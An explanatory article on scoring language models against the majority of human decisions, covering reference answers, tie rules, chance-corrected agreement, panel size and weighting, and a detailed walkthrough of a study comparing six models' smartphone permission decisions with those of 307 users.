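# Using the Majority of Human Decisions to Judge Whether a Language Model Reflects User Preferences

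## What does it mean to treat the majority's decision as correct?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly make small decisions for people, such as which emails to answer or whether an app may read the phone's address book. Researchers often use a simple test to find out whether a model decides as its users would. They ask many people and the model the same questions, take the most common human answer to each question as correct, and count how often the model gives it. The resulting score is easy to produce and understand, but it treats the majority's answer as everyone's.

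Suppose a weather app asks for a phone's location, and an assistant has to allow or deny the request. Researchers describe the request to 100 users, of whom 60 would deny it and 40 would allow it. Treating the majority's decision as correct means counting the assistant as right if it denies the request and wrong if it allows it.

Scoring a model on this item (one question or task in a test) requires a reference answer, the answer that counts as correct. Machine learning researchers more often call this a "gold label" or "ground truth". The second term comes from remote sensing, where it has been used since the 1960s for measurements taken at ground level rather than from far away. It implies that the correct answer can be measured, but no instrument can measure the right response to a weather app's location request, which has at least four possible ground truths. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff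 (2026) argue in *Position* that even in the sciences a ground truth depends on choices that could have been made differently, so one task can have several.

### Four possible reference answers

The majority label is the answer that more than half of the people gave, here "deny". With three or more options, the most common answer can fall short of half, and it is then a plurality label. The majority label shows what most people would do. A researcher who wants to know what each person would do can instead use each user's own decision, which gives 100 reference answers for the one request. By that standard, an assistant that denies the request on every phone is right 60 times and wrong 40 times.

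An evaluation can also keep the whole split. The vote share of an answer is the proportion of people who chose it, so for the weather app "deny" has a vote share of 0.6 and "allow" 0.4. Vote shares show how divided people are, whereas the majority label is "deny" whether the split is 98 to 2 or 60 to 40. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) describes evaluations of this kind under the name "soft labels". They compare the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers with the human vote shares. A model that gave "deny" a probability of 99% would do badly on the weather app, even though it picked the majority's answer.

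Finally, experts or a written rule can determine the correct answer without a poll. "Correct" then means what should happen under a stated standard. For example, a rule might allow a request only when the user has started something that cannot work without the permission. That rule would deny the weather app's request, because the user can type in the name of a town instead.

People write rules, so a rule also depends on human judgement, even if it looks more objective than a vote. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a much-used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous. Its labels come from a field guide, and mushrooms of unknown edibility were put in the poisonous class. That policy is sensible for someone picking mushrooms to eat, but in the dataset it looks like a fact about the mushrooms, and the dataset no longer shows which ones were merely unknown. A rule that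 denies every doubtful permission request likewise makes a cautious policy look like a fact about the requests. Experts' decisions are no more secure a standard when the question calls for judgement. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) worked with nine specialists who had scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, they stress that experts can score the same proposal very differently and that one expert's scores can shift over time.

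The four notions of correctness answer different questions, so none of them is the true one that the others approximate. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, a study of real smartphone permissions, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) call the ideal decisions unobtainable and deliberately use several notions of correctness.

### Mistakes and differences

In a 60–40 split, whether the majority label should be treated as correct depends a good deal on why the minority disagreed, and the vote count does not include their reasons.

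If the researchers had instead asked whether this app needs the phone's location to show a forecast, anyone could find the answer by installing the app and typing in a town. If the forecast appeared, the 40 people who thought the location was necessary would be wrong, and most of them would presumably admit it.

Now suppose the request is the original one and all 100 users know exactly how the app works. Sharing the location saves some typing but gives a company a record of where the phone has been. Sixty of them think this is a bad trade and 40 think it is a good one, and nobody is mistaken. Polling another 900 people would make the 60% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show that the 40 were wrong.

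Combining votes is a method for the first situation. If people are each more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently, their errors tend to cancel, as Condorcet showed in 1785. This argument assumes a fact that holds whatever the voters think, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. Other defences of majority rule need no such fact, such as that it treats voters equally and leaves the fewest people on the losing side. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) describes the dispute as one over whether political outcomes should be right or fair. But the fairness arguments concern a group that has to adopt one decision for all its members, and a hundred phone users don't have to share the same settings.

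Plank gives examples of where a majority vote does and doesn't make sense. It makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?", since people who look properly will nearly all agree, but often not for "Is this comment toxic?". Some factual questions are also unsuited to a majority vote. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) assembled questions on which people can be expected to divide. One is whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, which is a matter of taste. Another is whether there are parallel universes. That question presumably has a true answer, but a majority for "yes" would not be evidence that they exist, because nobody is in a position to know.

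Other disagreements mix knowledge with values. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reviews research on labelling abusive language in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what counts as hate speech. It also discusses a study of gang-related tweets in which people from the communities being discussed drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. The community members may well have understood the tweets better, but they would be few on a general crowdsourcing platform, and a majority vote would discard their answers as mistakes.

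People do have lapses of attention, which makes the matter hard. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in how people read the task, error, and the effect of forced choice. A forced-choice format allows only one answer, even if the person finds several acceptable. Some of the 100 phone users may not care either way about the weather app, but they had to choose an answer, and the 60 to 40 split counts that answer as a preference.

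Separating errors from legitimate variation after the fact takes extra work, usually by going back to the people who answered. *VariErr NLI* (2024) is a dataset built for this purpose, with English sentence pairs for which people judge how one sentence relates to the other. It uses people's explanations of their labels, and a later check of whether those labels are valid, to identify errors. *VariErr NLI* also notes that little is known about where the boundary between error and legitimate variation lies. A test that records only "allow" or "deny" lacks the information needed to separate them.

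### How the majority label became the usual standard

Early work on combining people's answers focused on their mistakes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with patient records, where many entries are subject to measurement error. Its method estimates how often each observer errs, even when the patient's true response is unknown. The method assumes that a true response exists, which is usually reasonable for a medical record.

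Crowdsourcing made it routine to combine several people's answers into one. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (2008), Snow, O'Connor and colleagues tested whether untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs, could replace expert labellers of text. They collected ten answers per item on five tasks, a total of nearly 22,000 labels, for about $26. One task was to decide whether "president" in each of 177 passages meant the head of a company, the head of the United States, or the head of another country. The workers' majority matched the expert label in every case but one. In that case, a sentence about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, the expert label was wrongly "head of a company", and nine of the ten workers disagreed with it.

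This is about as good as majority voting gets. The question had a correct answer, and Snow and colleagues could compare the crowd's answers with an independent set of labels. Later projects often had no independent labels, and sometimes their questions had no correct answer. For ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs from 2009, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked whether pictures showed a given thing, and a picture was included if enough workers agreed that it did. ImageNet used agreement to decide whether a label was correct, whereas Snow and colleagues had tested in 2008 how well that worked.

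Language model developers adopted the same practice. They show people two responses to a prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to produce responses like the preferred one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the standard approach treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a common ground truth, and that many prominent systems also reduce the votes to a majority label before training. They point out that when annotators want different things, this approach chooses whose preference wins rather than estimating a truth they share.

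In 2023 researchers began using strong models to judge other models' answers, and needed to show that these judges could be trusted. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The paper concluded that GPT-4's judgements closely align with the majority of humans. That may be a fair inference, but the 85% is the rate of agreement with randomly chosen individuals, not with a majority label.

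Guerdan and colleagues (2025) describe an established procedure for validating such judges. Several people rate each item, and the evaluator merges their ratings into one gold label and treats high agreement with the gold labels as evidence that the judge is good. The reason for merging ratings is often practical. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) note that properly established gold labels tend to require experts, who are expensive and hard to get, so researchers use the collective responses of several annotators instead. These responses come close to the correct label when the question is about birds, but when it is about what a person wants from a phone, it is not clear that there is a correct label to approximate.

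### Three claims that one score can seem to support

Suppose the assistant denies the weather app and matches the majority label on most other requests as well. Its majority agreement, the share of items on which the model's decision equals the majority label, is then high. Someone who concludes from this that the assistant reflects what users want could mean at least three different things.

One claim is that the model predicts the common choice. The model's agreement with the majority is direct evidence for this, provided the people in the sample resemble the people the claim is about. Predicting the common choice is sometimes enough, for instance when a phone maker has to pick a single factory setting.

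Reflecting user preferences can also mean that the model serves the particular person using it. A measure closer to this is individual agreement, the share of single human decisions that the model's decision matches, calculated over all users or for one user. Individual agreement can differ from agreement with the majority for the same model outputs. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models' labels for a set of texts with those of individual human coders and with the label that at least two of three coders had chosen. The models generally agreed more closely with the majority labels than with the individuals, although the texts and the models' labels were the same in both comparisons.

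Even an assistant that perfectly matches one person's choices may not serve that person well. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) warns that preferences are an unreliable guide to what people want. Someone who denies the weather app's request because it popped up at a bad moment may be annoyed the next morning to find no local forecast. An assistant that copied the denial would have matched the user's decision without helping the user.

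The remaining claim is that the model decides well. Counting users' choices cannot establish this, because it requires a standard that does not come from the vote. If most users would let a torch app read their contacts, an assistant that refuses is marked wrong for disagreeing with the majority, though its decision is arguably better. A model can also be marked correct for a worse decision. A user who has just pressed a button marked "use my current location" has good reason to want the request granted. A model that denies it because 60 out of 100 people said they would deny location access to weather apps in general is still marked correct, even though the button then fails to work.

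## How is agreement with the majority calculated?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) built an automatic grader for flagging chatbot replies that agree with the user when they shouldn't. To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 prompt-reply pairs. The grader's label matched the majority label on 275 of them, so its majority agreement was 275/299, or 92%.

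For a test with N items, the formula is:

A = (1/N) × Σ 1[mᵢ = yᵢ]

Here mᵢ is the model's decision on item i and yᵢ is the majority label. The bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they differ, and Σ adds these values over all items. Researchers have to produce the majority labels before applying the formula, and they make many of the choices that affect the score at that stage.

### From raw answers to one label

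The first step is to collect several decisions per item, commonly three to five, according to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026). It matters whether people answer alone. The three labellers of the 299 pairs first answered alone, then discussed the pairs they disagreed on and settled on final labels. People can correct mistakes through discussion, but they may also give up real differences of opinion, so the labellers' 92% is not directly comparable with a score against people who never spoke to each other.

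Next, the researchers decide which answers to merge and which to drop. Suppose a taxi app asks for the phone's location and 100 people choose among four answers: 42 deny the request, 25 allow it, 20 allow it once and 13 are not sure. "Deny" is the most common answer. If the researchers merge the two kinds of permission, "allow" leads by 45 to 42, though with less than half of the votes. If they also drop the 13 who were not sure, "allow" has 45 of 87 votes, or 52%, and becomes the majority label. A model that denies the request matches the leading answer in the first count but not in the other two.

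Merging these two answers makes sense if the question is whether the app gets the location now. Groschupp and colleagues merged them for this reason in their permission study, where they also excluded "not sure". Merging makes less sense if the question is what standing permission people want, because someone who chose "allow once" could have given standing permission and didn't. Dropping "not sure" is also a problem, because some of those 13 people may have wanted the assistant to ask them first, and an assistant that asks can no longer match anyone's answer.

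Ties are impossible when an odd number of people choose between two options, but most other designs allow them. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, three people labelled each item, and on 11 of 243 items all three chose different labels. Large panels make ties less common but still allow them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses three datasets of 1,000 items with 100 human labels each, and 28 items had an exact tie for first place, for example 49 to 49 with 2 votes for a third answer. The permission study had one tie in 111 tasks.

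When a vote is tied, researchers can leave the item out, send it to a reviewer, as *AURA-Eval* did with its unresolved cases, or apply a fixed rule. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines the votes of eleven language models and breaks ties by choosing the tied label that comes first alphabetically. For permission requests, that rule would turn every tie into "allow" and favour permissive models. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) had five experts mark a chemistry assistant's answers and used the lowest tied mark, which favours strict models.

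An arbitrary tie rule does little harm when ties are rare. The alphabetical rule decided only 0.44% of cases. But ties can be very common. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between two model responses. Two paid crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie rule decided about half of the "expert majority" labels. Depending on the tie rule, the expert label differed from the crowd label in 36.6% to 49.8% of all comparisons, even though the votes were the same.

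A majority agreement score applies to a model with a particular prompt and reply format, and another format could produce a rather different score. Jha had a language model judge 500 comparisons twice, changing only the reply format, from a small structured record to a bare answer. The model gave the same verdict both times on 47.2% of them. In a separate check on three models, swapping the order of the two responses reversed between 24% and 45% of the verdicts.

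### Leaving out the close items

Some researchers exclude more than ties, counting only the items on which more than half of the people agreed. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) reports its results both ways.

SNEAK is a test based on the party game The Chameleon. Players see a list of up to twelve words, and everyone except the chameleon knows which word is the secret. A good clue shows the other players that its author knows the secret word without giving it away to the chameleon. Avsian and Heck use language models to judge these clues, and compared the models with people on 117 items, with five people per item. In the "ally" task, the judge is told the secret word and picks which of six clues came from someone who also knew it. In the "chameleon" task, the judge sees one clue and guesses the secret word.

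When five people choose among twelve words, a word can win with two votes if the other three votes go to three different words. The models matched these plurality labels on 88.9% of the ally items and 66.7% of the chameleon items. Counting only items with a strict majority raised agreement to 91.7% and 74.2%. The models' answers were the same, but the stricter rule excluded some of the items that divided people.

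Avsian and Heck don't report how many items this removed, but their percentages imply that it was at least 12 of the 117 on the chameleon task. Agreement on all 117 items was 66.7%, or 78 matches. Even if every removed item was a mismatch, raising agreement to 74.2% with 78 matches requires cutting the total to about 105 items. The higher figure describes how the models do when people mostly agree with each other. An assistant on a real phone will also get requests that divide people, so the lower figure is more useful for judging how it would do.

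Avsian and Heck also compared the probability the models gave to the correct answer with the share of people who chose it. The correlation was 0.61 on the ally task and 0.39 on the chameleon task, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship. Squaring these figures shows that one measure accounts for 37% of the variation in the other on the ally task and 15% on the chameleon task. Avsian and Heck call this moderate alignment, which seems generous for the chameleon task. The models gave the most common human answer on two thirds of the chameleon items, but their probabilities poorly predicted how many people would find the secret word.

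### Agreement by chance

Suppose the majority denies 90 of 100 requests. A model that always denies, without even reading the requests, scores 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The observed agreement is pₒ. The expected agreement, pₑ, is how often the model and the majority would agree if each kept its overall denial rate but their decisions were paired at random. The model denies 100% of requests and the majority denies 90%, so they would both deny 1.00 × 0.90 = 90% of the time and both allow 0 × 0.10 = 0% of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 0.90, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

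A second model also scores 90%, but it denies 90 requests and allows 10. It agrees with the majority on 85 denials and 5 permissions. Its expected agreement is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, so its kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Both models have the same majority agreement, but the second allows half of the requests that the majority would allow, while the first allows none of them.

Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and works with any number of raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from the overall mix of labels. That mix is calculated from everyone's pooled answers, whereas kappa keeps each rater's rate separate. For the model that always denies, the pool has 190 denials and 10 permissions, and two answers drawn from it at random differ about 9.5% of the time. The observed disagreement is 10%, so alpha is about −0.05,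 slightly worse than chance.

Both measures depend heavily on how rare the less common answer is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports raw agreement and alpha for three human coders on 14 sets of political texts. Pairs of coders agreed on 88.0% of the labels for fiscal policy and 88.7% of those for "Western dysfunction". But alpha was 0.73 for fiscal policy and 0.39 for "Western dysfunction", where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Each set had only 100 texts, and in sets as lopsided as the second, changing a single label can shift alpha a lot.

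In their drug-discovery study, Granqvist and colleagues found low kappa between the experts and the model for two of the four qualities they assessed. The experts' majority never gave a bad mark for either quality. Granqvist and colleagues attribute most of the low kappa to this, and advise reading the plain match rate alongside kappa. Their advice seems right for permission requests too. The model that always denies agrees with the majority 90 times out of 100. Its kappa of 0 means that this agreement is no evidence that the model can tell one request from another, not that its denials are wrong.

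### How a small panel picks the wrong majority

The majority among three people isn't always the majority among the users they come from. Suppose 60% of users would deny a request and researchers ask three users at random. The panel's majority is "deny" if all three deny it or if exactly two do:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The 3 is there because any of the three people could be the one who disagrees. The panel's majority is right 65% of the time, so about one in three such items gets the wrong label. *Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the same binomial calculation to decide how many workers should label an image. There, a wrong label is one that contradicts a true answer, but the calculation also works for preferences if the population's majority replaces the true answer.

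The table shows how often a random panel has the same majority as its population.

| Split in the population | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–45 | 57% | 59% | 84% |
| 60–40 | 65% | 68% | 98% |
| 90–10 | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Increasing a panel from three people to five barely helps when opinion on an item is closely divided, and three people are nearly always enough when most people agree. A test with small panels is therefore reliable only on requests that most people would decide the same way.

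Wrong labels also narrow the gaps between models' scores. On a test where the population splits 60–40 on every item and the majority of a three-person panel sets each label, a model that always gives the population's majority answer would score only about 65%. If models' errors are unrelated to the panels' errors, a model that gives the population's answer 90% of the time would score 62% and one that does so 70% of the time would score 56%, so a real difference of 20 points would appear as a difference of 6.

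One remedy is partial credit. *STABLEVAL* (2026) replaces the all-or-nothing majority label with credit based on the estimated probability of each label, so one changed vote can't swing an item from fully right to fully wrong. Another is to compare whole distributions of answers. Pandita and colleagues simulated two models, one that drew its answers from human ratings and another that did the same but had 30% of its answers randomly altered. They then found how many human labels a statistical test needed to tell the two apart. On DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety, the test needed 5,000 labels when it used accuracy against the plurality label, but 1,000 when it used a measure that compared the full distributions.

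### Few items, and unequal ones

The items are a sample too. If they are independent, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(A(1 − A)/N). This gives a range of 89% to 95% for the grader that matched 275 of 299 labels, and 58% to 75% for the chameleon task, which had 78 matches out of 117.

These ranges are too narrow because they are calculated as if the majority labels were fixed. The same people usually answer many items, so one unusually cautious participant can push a lot of the labels towards "deny". Pandita and colleagues deal with this by resampling both items and raters. They draw a new set of each at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then recalculate the score. They do this 1,000 times to see how much the score varies.

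In their simulation with 5,000 DICES labels, the accuracy difference between the two models had a p-value of 0.045 when they resampled whole raters. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equally good.) When they drew raters separately for each item, which ignores each rater's consistent habits, the p-value fell to 0.019, overstating the evidence. On a set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, accounting for the batches raised the number of labels needed from 500 to 2,500.

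A plain average also gives every item the same weight, so the result depends on the mix of items the researchers chose. The 111 tasks in the permission study fall into four types, with 84, 15, 6 and 6 tasks. Over all tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a majority agreement of 86% and Mistral Medium 3 had 84%. If the four types are weighted equally instead, Mistral Medium 3 is ahead, with 88% to GPT-4.1's 82%.

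Weighting the types equally is no more correct than using the original weights, and it gives a lot of influence to types with six tasks each. A model that matches the majority on only 60% of such requests in general would still match it on all six about 5% of the time. The best weights for predicting how an assistant would do in practice would be based on how often each kind of request comes up in use, which can't be learned from a list of test items.

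Pooling can also distort kappa. In the drug-discovery study, the experts' kappa with each other was 0.63 for how complete an answer was, but only between 0.12 and 0.27 for the other three qualities. Pooling all four qualities gave a kappa of 0.54, well above their average, because differences between the qualities count as agreement in the pooled figure.

### Participants and users

The 98% figure for a panel of 101 depends on drawing the panel at random from the users. If the panel comes from some other group, asking more people only gives a more precise estimate of that group's majority.

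The effect of choosing different annotators is clearest when there are no tied votes to break. Jha selected the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts' label still differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of them, and the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha also had three language models each judge a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowd 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts. A developer could therefore raise a model's measured agreement by hiring crowd workers instead of experts, without changing the model.

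For a phone assistant, the relevant group is the people who will use it, but studies usually recruit from online panels. Even a deliberate effort to match a population can fall short. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes an attempt to recruit people in the right proportions for *Community Alignment*, a dataset of preferences from five countries. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and many of their answers came late or incomplete. The researchers found a subset of 775 participants in India that was within 5% of their targets for gender, age and ethnicity, but they warn against treating even that subset as fully representative.

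Survey researchers use weights to correct for known imbalances in a sample. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which groups A and B are the same size in the population, but A makes up two thirds of the sample. People in A get a weight of 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75, and people in B get 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5.

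Suppose the sample has six people from A and three from B. Five of the six from A would allow a request, and everyone else would deny it. The raw vote is 5 to 4 for "allow". The weighted vote is 5 × 0.75 = 3.75 for "allow" and 0.75 + 3 × 1.5 = 5.25 for "deny", so the majority label changes to "deny".

This happens only when the vote is fairly close and the groups really differ, and many items meet neither condition. When Eckman and colleagues trained models to detect offensive tweets on simulated labels from unbalanced groups, the models' accuracy hardly fell. Their probabilities moved further from the true vote shares, but weighting largely corrected this. However, weighting can only correct for characteristics that researchers have measured and whose share in the population they know. People who sign up for paid online studies may be more willing to share personal data than others of the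 same age and gender, and weighting by age and gender would not correct for that difference.

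## What happened when models were compared with 307 phone users?

Groschupp and colleagues, researchers at ETH Zurich and the technology company Huawei, also recruited the users in their permission study through a paid online panel, Prolific. The users were English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom. Of the 393 people who finished, the researchers kept 307, leaving out those who failed attention checks or seemed to have pasted in their answers. About half of the 307 lived in each country, and their median age was 42. The researchers posted the study in November 2025 and later revised it, which changed some of the results. The highest agreement with the majority, for example, fell from 88% to 86%.

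The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could answer permission requests for phone users, who get so many that they often answer carelessly. They had in mind an assistant that would read a short statement of the user's preferences once, then allow or deny each request by itself.

### What the participants and the models did

Participants first wrote the statement by answering four questions about how comfortable they were with sharing personal information, how they weighed privacy against convenience, which kinds of information they found sensitive, and how they decided whom to trust. Some typed into a form and others talked to a chatbot that could ask follow-up questions. The median time to write the statement was about eight minutes.

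The researchers then paired each of 14 popular apps, including WhatsApp, Uber, Tinder and Netflix, with each of six permissions (calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone and photos) to make 84 tasks. Each task showed only the app's name and the permission requested. Each participant decided on 36 of these tasks, covering six apps, preferably ones they knew. They then decided on 16 of another 27 tasks, which came with a short scenario and screenshots.

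Two of the researchers sorted the 27 scenarios into three types by a written rule:

- In the six essential scenarios, the user wants to do something that can't work without the permission. For example, the user presses the camera button in WhatsApp to start a video call. The expected decision is to allow.
- In the six sensitive scenarios, the request has no stated benefit, or has nothing to do with the app's purpose or with what the user is doing. In one, the user likes a post on Instagram and the app asks for the camera. The expected decision is to deny.
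- The other 15 scenarios are discretionary. Netflix, for instance, offers to adjust the volume to the noise in the room and asks for the microphone. These have no expected decision.

Groschupp and colleagues call the expected decisions "expert" recommendations, but the decisions come from the researchers' own rule, not from a separate panel of experts.

Participants could always answer that they were not sure. In the scenarios they could also say that they would never be in that situation, so someone with no interest in the Netflix feature didn't have to deny the request. The analysis excludes both answers, so the results describe only people who had made up their minds. That left 14,682 decisions, 10,472 without a scenario and 4,210 with one, and between 90 and 209 decisions on each scenario task. If all 307 participants answered all 52 of their tasks, the exclusions removed about 5% of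 the answers without a scenario and 14% of those with one.

The models received the same information, with the screenshots described in words. They were instructed to act as an expert on app permissions, to consider things such as the risks, the convenience and whether there was another way to do the same thing, and to be cautious when unsure. They were not asked to predict what most users would do, so any agreement with the majority is between people deciding for themselves and a model giving rather cautious advice.

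### Six models and the majority

Groschupp and colleagues tested six generic models, which had no information about any particular user. The table gives their majority agreement in per cent. The bottom row gives the number of sensitive requests that each model denied, as expected under the rule.

| Tasks | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Mistral Medium 3 | Grok 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
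| No scenario (84) | 84 | 89 | 80 | 82 | 88 | 75 |
| Discretionary (15) | 60 | 73 | 67 | 87 | 67 | 73 |
| Essential (6) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Sensitive (6) | 50 | 67 | 67 | 83 | 83 | 50 |
| All (111) | 80 | 86 | 78 | 84 | 85 | 75 |
| Sensitive requests denied | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

GPT-4.1 matched the majority on about 96 of the 111 tasks and DeepSeek-V3 on about 83. The top three models were within about three tasks of each other, so their order means little. GPT-5 scored eight points lower than GPT-4.1, so newer models from the same company did not always do better.

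In the essential scenarios, all six models allowed all six requests, and a majority of users allowed each one too. In the discretionary scenarios, the models matched the majority on between 9 and 13 of the 15 tasks (60% to 87%).

The sensitive scenarios are the most interesting, because here the study has two reference answers for the same request. The majority of users denied only four of the six. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 denied all six and so matched the expected decision every time, but this gave them a majority agreement of just 67%. Grok 3 let half of the requests through and scored 83%. A developer choosing between these models by majority agreement would prefer the one that granted three requests it should have refused. (The paper's text puts the top of the range for sensitive tasks at 100%, but its table goes no higher than 83%.)

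One of the two requests that most users allowed came from Airbnb. The user starts a search for a trip three months away, and the app asks for the phone's location. The user's current location is irrelevant to where they should stay then, so the expected decision is to deny, but 71% of participants allowed it. Mistral Medium 3 also allowed it, and that single decision raised its majority agreement on the sensitive tasks from 67% to 83%.

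The 71% may not have been wrong to give a well-known travel company information it didn't need. Doing so was careless but not obviously harmful, and some of them may not mind. Groschupp and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the apps because all 14 were reputable. Granting the Instagram request is more clearly a mistake, since it is hard to think of anything the user gains from it. With only six sensitive tasks, each is worth 17 percentage points, so a reader who disagrees with the rule about one or two of them gets quite a different result.

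### Two models and the individuals

The researchers compared only two of the six models with individual users. They chose GPT-4o because its confidence was related to the size of the majority, and Mistral Medium 3 because it agreed well with the majority on tasks that had no expected decision. They did not include GPT-4.1, the model that scored 86%.

GPT-4o matched the majority on 80% of tasks but only 66.49% of individual decisions. Mistral Medium 3 matched 84% and 67.40%, respectively. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because a decision that matches the majority still differs from the minority's decisions. On the essential tasks, both models matched every majority but still missed 8% of individual decisions.

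An individual agreement of about 67% is less of an improvement over simple rules than it might seem. Participants denied 56% of all requests, so an assistant that denied everything would have an individual agreement of 56%. One that allowed the six essential requests and denied everything else would reach about 61%.

Groschupp and colleagues then gave the models each user's privacy statement and reran them on the tasks that user had completed. The table shows individual agreement, in per cent, before and after.

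| Tasks | GPT-4o, generic | GPT-4o, personalised | Mistral, generic | Mistral, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 67.78 | 70.98 | 66.30 | 69.83 |
| Discretionary | 56.98 | 65.94 | 65.16 | 65.50 |
| Essential | 92.18 | 91.42 | 92.18 | 90.99 |
| Sensitive | 50.97 | 55.25 | 61.06 | 61.57 |
| All | 66.49 | 70.42 | 67.40 | 69.93 |

Personalisation helped modestly. The average participant made about 48 decisions, of which the generic GPT-4o matched about 32 and the personalised one about 34. GPT-4o improved most on the discretionary tasks, where it had agreed with the majority least of the six models and had the most room to improve. Mistral Medium 3 was already good at these tasks and barely changed.

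Other researchers have since confused the two kinds of score. The study's first version reported 88% agreement with the majority, but *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) says that a model given users' statements reached up to 88% alignment with user decisions. The personalised models, which read those statements, matched about 70% of decisions. The mistake is easy to make because the study's abstract presents the 86% as evidence that language models can reflect users' preferences well.

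The personalised models were also less likely to allow a request that the user denied. This mistake fell from 16.36% to 10.43% of all decisions for GPT-4o, and from 10.09% to 6.42% for Mistral Medium 3. The opposite mistake, denying a request that the user allowed, rose slightly, from about 17% to 19% for GPT-4o and from about 23% to 24% for Mistral Medium 3. Someone who cares mainly about privacy will think this a good trade, but a user whose apps keep failing to work may not.

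On the sensitive tasks, personalisation made Mistral Medium 3 more permissive. The share of decisions that went against the expected denial rose from 14.98% to 24.26%. Groschupp and colleagues explain such cases by users who describe themselves as very liberal with permissions, but the results only weakly support the defence that the model was giving those users what they wanted. Out of 981 decisions, the personalised model allowed a net 91 more requests than the generic one. Users had allowed just over half of these themselves (48) and denied the other 43.

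For each model, a single scenario accounted for every violation. All 147 of the generic Mistral Medium 3's violations concerned the Airbnb search. All 162 of the generic GPT-4o's came from a scenario in which WhatsApp warns that the phone's storage is full and asks for access to the photos to delete blurry ones. Because the hundreds of participants responded to the same six requests, the percentages are weak evidence of how often either model would grant other unnecessary requests.

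### Who gained from personalisation, and who lost

The generic models' agreement with individual participants varied widely, from 26.92% to 91.49%, with a median of 67.31% for GPT-4o and 70.73% for Mistral Medium 3. Some of this variation is noise. If every participant had the same underlying rate of 67%, scores based on 48 decisions would still vary by about 13 points in either direction. The observed range is much wider, so the models really did match some people's decisions much better than others'.

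Personalisation widened the range of agreement between the models and individual participants. Both models matched some participants on every decision, but the lowest scores fell to 17.07% and 21.95%. The largest gain for one person was 54.55 percentage points and the largest loss was 33.33. The average gain per person was 4.02 points for GPT-4o and 2.55 for Mistral Medium 3. The paper's conclusion that personalised models mirrored users' decisions between 55% and 91% of the time refers to the range across types of task, which is much narrower than the range across people.

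The researchers read the statements of the users whose scores changed most. Those whose scores rose tended to have strong views and act on them. One wrote "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs" and then mostly did so. Some of those whose scores fell had written permissive statements but made strict decisions, or the reverse. Others had written a balanced statement and made mixed decisions, which gave the model little useful information.

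People who decide case by case would benefit most from an assistant with judgement, but their statements were the least useful to the models. Someone who always allows or always denies can say so in one sentence, though an ordinary settings menu could serve that person just as well. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to configure an assistant with a paragraph of text.

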